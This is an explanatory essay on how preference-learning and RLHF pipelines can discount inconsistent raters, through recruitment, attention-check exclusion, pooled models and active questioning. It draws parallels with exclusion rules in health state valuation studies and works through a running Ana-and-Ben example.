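Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the question. (Ben does so 38 percent of the time and Ana 2 percent.) Participants were less stable when the choice was difficult, when they used more features or when they took longer to decide. The researchers measured difficulty by how close the two patients were on each participant's own estimated scale, so some of the instability probably comes from near-indifference.

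The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models agreed. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features at first and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Used more features at first and fewer later |
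| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features and changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and often changed their importance |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models are most like Ben, if he has a fixed preference and makes random errors. The results for the 153 people in the last row are harder to interpret, because someone who answers erratically will produce a different fitted model in each session by chance, even if their preferences never change. Two trends are better evidence of real change, since random error alone would cause neither. Agreement between models was slightly lower for sessions further apart (a correlation of −0.12), and predictions for the 153 people got worse with time in three of four tests.

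Individual models' rate of wrong predictions was 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 most stable people. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points.

Keswani and colleagues emphasize that people's choices don't show why they began choosing differently. If people came to rely on fewer features because they were tired, a system should trust their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should trust the later ones. The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

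Circumstances can also make a consistent person look erratic. Suppose the grandparent always wants the window open when the room is warm and shut when it is cool. If the robot doesn't record the temperature, the requests may look random, and the robot may estimate β as 0. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets for training language models seldom include direct measures of a rater's state or of what the rater saw earlier, and don't always identify the rater reliably. So developers usually can't check whether a change of state explains an inconsistent answer.

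Recording more circumstances helps only up to a point, because with enough of them a robot can explain any set of choices without attributing a single mistake to the person. It could infer, for example, that Ben prefers x on rainy Tuesdays. So designers have to assume in advance which circumstances could plausibly affect what someone wants.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Predictable mistakes can help a system learn what a person prefers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed more about a person's preferences than perfect rationality did, if the system modelled it correctly.

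One example is a driver who has to merge between two cars. Drivers who plan far ahead merge in much the same way whether or not they care about speed. Among short-sighted drivers, those who care a lot about speed try to overtake, while the others merge. With four possible sets of preferences, the behaviour of short-sighted drivers provided about half of the information needed to identify the right one, while the behaviour of drivers who planned further ahead provided almost none.

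Chan and colleagues used simulations because checking the results with real people would have required knowing their true preferences. When the system treated predictable irrationality as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong degree.

Suppose Ben's mistakes all come from a habit of taking whichever dish the robot names last. He does this on 76 percent of evenings, and on the others he picks the dish he prefers. If the robot varies the order at random, he picks y 62 percent of the time, as before. But a robot that knows about the habit can be certain that he prefers y as soon as he picks it when x was named last. There is a 96 percent chance of this happening within 25 evenings. If his errors were random, the dish he picked most often over 25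 evenings would be the one he prefers only 90 percent of the time.

If the robot always names x last, Ben will pick x on about three quarters of evenings. If it also doesn't know about the habit, it will conclude that he prefers x by more than 2, even with the correct average β of 0.5, and further answers will make it more confident.

Varying the order can show the robot that order affects Ben's choices, but not whether this is a mistake. He might enjoy going along with the latest suggestion. His family would probably call it a habit and say that he really wants y, and the robot would have to rely on a judgement like theirs.

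## Does this discounting happen in systems now being built?

Some of this discounting does happen. In published datasets, researchers have recruited people who can use a survey website, removed some of those who failed checks, and fitted one model to the remaining answers. The discount from β itself is harder to find because nobody is removed. Nobody seems to have measured it in an AI system that people use.

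### Who gets asked

Several of the studies above rely on ratings from PRISM, one of the best-documented datasets. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 responses. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalized training, says the team recruited the workers through Prolific, an online platform. The team recruited census-representative samples of 300 people for the UK and the US, matched on age, gender and ethnicity.

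A sample can match the census on those three characteristics and still leave out most people who find computers difficult. Participants had to complete a survey about themselves, write to a chatbot in English and score its replies, which no toddler and hardly anyone with advanced dementia could do. The quotas ensure that some participants are old, but only old people who do online surveys are included. Researchers have used PRISM's profiles to estimate β from age, religion, marital status and other characteristics, but not from disability.

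Other datasets come from far fewer people. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared the outputs of AI systems that work with several kinds of media. The paper argues that detailed written criteria leave less room for personal interpretation, so it matters less that the group is narrow. This is reasonable unless the criteria leave the answer partly to taste.

Even within a dataset, some people answer much more often than others. Anthropic's 2022 dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness had 115 annotators, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 28 of them supplied most of the comparisons. Those 28 must have averaged more than three times as many answers as the other 87. In a pooled model, this gives them nearly as large an advantage as Ana gets from her consistency, which makes each of her answers count as much as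 3.9 of Ben's.

Much less is known about the raters behind the most widely used systems. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025. The companies described the rating tasks fairly well but said little about how they chose and trained annotators, how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data, or how they filtered the answers. Recent documents gave especially little information about how human feedback was collected. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people these companies screened out, or whether those people were older or disabled.

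### Who gets removed

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings of how harmful AI-generated images are. The study included five attention checks for which the expected answer was "Not at all harmful". It marked 20 raters as low quality for completing too few ratings or too few of the checks. It also flagged people for suspicious patterns and reviewed each one by hand before deciding whether to discard their data.

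One of those patterns was choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times. The rule is reasonable because someone who clicks "not harmful" on everything passes all the attention checks, but it also flags people who sincerely find most of the images harmless. Thoughtful written comments could save a flagged rater from exclusion, which helps careful people with unusual views if they write easily.

Harder checks remove more people like Ben. Suppose the right answer to each of five checks is 6 better for him than the wrong one. He will get all five right 78 percent of the time, so a rule that requires a perfect score removes 22 percent of people like him and almost nobody like Ana. A test based on repeated close choices removes far more people like Ben. If 20 questions like the one about x and y each appear twice, and raters must give the same answer both times on at least 15, only 4 percent of people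 like him will pass. Those who pass do so by luck, since they are no more reliable than those who fail.

Developers can also remove comparisons rather than people. *Omni-Reward* dropped 15 percent of its samples because the annotators could not agree on which output was better, and another 23 percent because the criteria were too vague or too specific. If annotators are checking a shared standard, disagreement may well mean that the question is bad.

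The same rule would badly distort a dataset about personal preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben both answer the question about x and y many times, and the robot keeps only the rounds in which they agree. They agree on x when Ana answers correctly and Ben makes a mistake, which happens 37 percent of the time. They agree on y when Ben answers correctly and Ana makes a mistake, which happens 1 percent of the time. The filter therefore keeps Ben's mistakes and discards most of his correct answers. x wins 97 percent of the remaining rounds, up from 68 percent before filtering, and the pooled score in favour of x rises from 0.75 to 3.5. Bringing that score back to zero would take eight people like Ben, with the robot keeping only the rounds in which all eight agree with Ana.

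### Who gets asked more

Developers who pay for each answer have a reason to ask the most useful questions. Liu and colleagues note that data collection often involves choosing the next question based on earlier answers. According to the teaching material in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, using Fisher information to choose the questions could cut annotation costs by 80 percent.

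A later chapter warns about who loses from this, using Stanford's example of an AI assistant that learns to help 5,000 reviewers at a scientific conference. One reviewer, a senior professor with little teaching, writes 800 words per review. Another, a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week, writes 400 words at midnight. A system that takes length as a sign of expertise asks the professor more questions and learns the professor's style. The professor then uses the assistant more and supplies more data, while the junior researcher gets poor suggestions and stops using it. The chapter predicts that such a system will ask too few questions of junior reviewers, non-native English speakers, caregivers, and people in inconvenient time zones.

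The chapter uses a constructed example to make this argument, and nobody measured these effects at a real conference. Its list of disadvantaged groups comes from a rule that favours productive reviewers. The chapter treats choosing questions by information gain as a similar case because both rules put efficiency ahead of representation, but they can pick different people.

How the system divides its questions between Ana and Ben depends on what it is designed to learn. If it assumes that everyone has the same utilities, one answer from Ana to a close question provides as much information as 64 from Ben, so it will mostly ask her. If it is instead designed to reduce its total uncertainty about two separate preferences, it soon has enough information about Ana and asks Ben more often. With the approximate formulas and the prior used earlier, it would ask Ana 4 of its first 20 questions and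 Ben 16. Choosing questions by information gain can therefore help an erratic chooser whose preferences the system models separately, but it never helps someone with a β of 0, because the expected information gain from asking them is zero.

By the chapter's figures, a 10 percent advantage in the quality of help could grow to 40 percent after 15 rounds. For that to happen, doubling the number of questions would have to more than double the quality. If quality rose only with the square root of the number of questions, the advantage would fall to about 5 percent after one round and keep shrinking. The feedback loop is plausible, especially if people give up on a tool that serves them badly, but its size in any real system is unknown. The chapter's remedy, a minimum number of questions for each group, would protect people whether or not the gap grows, but it would make the system somewhat less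 efficient.

### How developers combine the answers

Some datasets record who gave each answer. PRISM links every rating to the rater's profile through a pseudonymous identifier. Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also keeps each person's preferences separate, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Such records let researchers check how much influence each person has, but a developer can still ignore them and fit one pooled model.

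Learning a separate reward model for each annotator doesn't by itself correct for differences in reliability either. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* does this but fits every model with a β of 1. Only its final vote keeps Ana's exaggerated scores from giving her extra influence.

The options that developers offer can make the discount worse. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about the kinds of response they preferred and compared the results with the output of 21 language models. The models' responses all matched the same 41 percent of people's preferences. When developers sample two responses from such models, the pair may hardly differ in anything a rater cares about. Ana's influence in a pooled model is then close to eight times Ben's, because her advantage is greatest when the responses differ little. The paper recommends producing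 deliberately different responses so that minority tastes are easier to learn, but larger differences would also help erratic choosers.

### Comparing the losses

The table shows the results of applying these practices to equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben. Influence is the average effect of recruiting and questioning one more person like Ben, divided by the same effect for one more person like Ana.

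| What happens to people like Ben | Influence compared with Ana |
|---|---|
| Nobody recruits them | 0% |
| They must agree with themselves on 15 of 20 close questions, then enter the pooled model | 1% |
| They must pass five easy checks, then enter the pooled model | 20% |
| They enter the pooled model without screening | 25% |
| The system knows each person's β and has 50 answers from each | 76% |

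Exclusion is the most severe form of discounting and the easiest to document, because researchers can count who is missing. The effect of filtering depends almost entirely on the test used to filter raters. In a rare attempt to measure that effect for AI data, Ghafouri and colleagues ran a simulation with the PluriHarms ratings and found that dropping the less consistent half of raters changed about 11 percent of decisions. The figures for pooling are calculated from the formula, and would hold for real raters only if their β values differed as much as Ana's and Ben's. To measure hidden weighting in a real reward model, researchers would need many repeated answers from identified people and some evidence of how much each person cared.

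### What happened in health valuation

Health economists have argued about inconsistent respondents for more than twenty years. To compare treatments, health services need a number for how good or bad a state of health is. On the usual scale, full health is 1, death is 0, and states that people consider worse than death are negative. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states, for example by saying how many years of life they would give up to avoid one. They then publish a "value set" for the whole country. Some answers look like mistakes, such as valuing one state above another that is better in every respect.

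*Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses and found that researchers had excluded between 0 and 65 percent of respondents. The people excluded tended to be older, less educated and less healthy. Older and sicker people are also the most likely to need the treatments that the results of these studies help to assess.

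The rules for excluding people differ a lot between studies. According to *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L*, Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people who had valued a better health state more than 0.5 below a worse one. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, which describes England's value set, excluded people who gave every state the same value or rated the worst state no lower than the mildest. *Utility elicitation in adults and children for allergic rhinoconjunctivitis* (Retzler et al., 2018), which asked adults and children in four countries about hay fever and asthma, removed anyone who had valued any state below 0.3. *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* combined several rules.

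| Study | People before exclusions | People removed |
|---|---|---|
| England's value set | 996 | 84 (8%) |
| Retzler and colleagues, adults | 1,454 | 219 (15%) |
| Retzler and colleagues, children aged 8 to 11 | 1,082 | 659 (61%) |
| Dermatology study | 1,684 | 1,159 (69%) |

The dermatology researchers had evidence of carelessness, since people spent 5 seconds or less on 21 percent of the valuations. (The figures leave out 317 people who would not trade any length of life for better health, whom the researchers handled separately.)

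The case for removing the children is weaker. Values below 0.3 were statistical outliers among adults but not among children, yet Retzler and colleagues considered the children's low values implausible and applied the same limit. Adults had also chosen between living with the symptoms and a treatment that might kill them, while children used a slider to show how well a child with the symptoms felt. A child who put the slider at 25 out of 100 may have misunderstood the task, or may have thought that a child who can't breathe properly feels awful. The limit excluded children of both kinds, and presumably made the illnesses look milder in the results than the children had judged them.

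How far an exclusion moves an average depends on two numbers:

change in the average = share excluded × (average of those kept − average of those excluded)

If the average for the people excluded differs by 0.5 from the average for those kept, excluding 8 percent of people moves the result by 0.04, and excluding 65 percent moves it by 0.33. Whether the result will rise or fall isn't always obvious in advance. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* tested seven sets of exclusion rules on the values people gave to health states in a rare inherited illness. The states kept a similar order under all seven, but their values changed. They were lowest when the researchers removed everyone with any of three irregularities, and highest when they removed only the people who had not rated pain as the least severe state.

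Devlin, Hansen and Kind (2002), in *Logical inconsistencies in survey respondents' health state valuations*, accept that excluding inconsistent answers can improve data quality but warn that it can make the results less representative. Using a postal survey of New Zealanders, they calculated two value sets, each handling inconsistent answers differently. They found no simple rule for every study, and advise researchers to report how much their results depend on the approach they choose. A developer could follow this advice by training a reward model with and without the people it had screened out, and reporting the difference.

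### The case against deleting "irrational" answers

*Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (Lancsar and Louviere, 2006) examines surveys in which people choose between options with several features. Researchers had deleted people for choosing an option that was worse in every listed respect, or for always deciding by a single feature. Lancsar and Louviere give reasons why many of the deleted answers might be rational, though they don't believe that every answer is. For example, someone may choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical clinics because they take the price as a sign of quality, and someone who always picks the nearest clinic may have no car.

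Lancsar and Louviere warn that deleting answers that look erratic can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and leave less data to estimate from. They add that the standard theory of choice may be able to account for these answers, because it already includes a random part. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for instance, Ben has a 38 percent chance of choosing the worse option, so a researcher who deletes him for doing so once removes someone whose behavior fits the model.

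This is a strong argument against deleting people for one or two odd choices, but a weaker one against excluding someone who clicked through the whole survey without reading it, since those answers don't reflect any preferences. It also doesn't address the pooled model that researchers may fit after keeping Ben's answers.

### The nearest measurement of hidden weighting

In *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) tested two health valuation models using data from Americans who compared pairs of lives that differed in health and length. The standard model gave everyone the same β and the same discount rate, which describes how much less people value later years. The second model let both vary between people.

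In a group of 1,229 people, the value of a year in the worst state of health rose from −0.545 to −0.191. This lowers the value of restoring someone from that state to full health for a year from 1.545 healthy years to 1.191, a drop of 23 percent. That difference could affect which treatments a health service pays for.

The estimated differences in β were also large. Someone one standard deviation above the middle of the distribution had a β 7.4 times that of someone one standard deviation below it, which is close to the ratio between Ana and Ben. But the model assumes everyone puts the same values on health problems, so part of this spread may reflect how strongly people feel about health.

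The shift in the worst state's value doesn't cleanly measure hidden weighting either, because it could come from letting β vary or from letting the discount rate vary. Letting only β vary changed the value to −0.134, and letting only the discount rate vary changed it to −0.118. Jumamyradov and colleagues also caution that their estimation method can be biased. The study shows that assuming one β for everyone can greatly change a published value, but it doesn't identify whose preferences the standard model had discounted.

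### Written principles and feedback from AI

Human comparisons now influence language models' behavior less than they did in 2022. Chalkidis describes a shift from large collections of human ratings towards data generated by models. In one approach, developers write principles, have a model produce responses that follow them, and train on the contrast between those responses and ordinary ones. Models that reason at length before answering can learn from similar examples that include the reasoning. A Manning textbook also describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation.

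This reduces the hidden weighting, because consistent people can't get extra weight in comparisons that no person makes. But it also shifts influence from nearly everyone to whoever writes the principles. Chalkidis found that all the developers aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but often left unclear who had chosen these aims and rarely explained what should happen when the aims conflict. This could be better or worse for Ben. A principle that models should be patient with confused users would help him more than any number of his own ratings, but he has no say in whether anyone writes it.

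Feedback from AI may also pass on discounting from earlier human data. If a model that judges responses was trained on pooled human comparisons, its judgements could repeat the preferences of the people who counted most in that data. Chalkidis's survey gives no figures on how often this happens.

### Assistants that adapt to one person

Nobody can outvote Ben when an assistant serves only him, but the assistant learns his preferences slowly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* cites research in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a new user's reward model. With the prior used earlier, ten answers bring the estimate of Ana's preference to 98 percent of its true size, but Ben's to only 38 percent. If the assistant instead follows the majority of ten answers to the same question, and tosses a coin when they are split evenly, it will choose the wrong option 22 percent of the time for Ben and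 almost never for Ana. More answers would fix the problem if Ben is willing to keep giving them.

Personalized systems can also discount erratic people's preferences, because they usually share most of their parts across users. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, the shared parts are the few basic tastes that best explain everybody's comparisons. Adding a taste that fits Ana improves the explanation of each of her answers 20 times as much as adding one that fits Ben does for each of his. If there is room for only one, the system may leave out a taste that only erratic people share. Ben could then answer questions for years without the assistant learning what he wants, because it would have no way to represent it.
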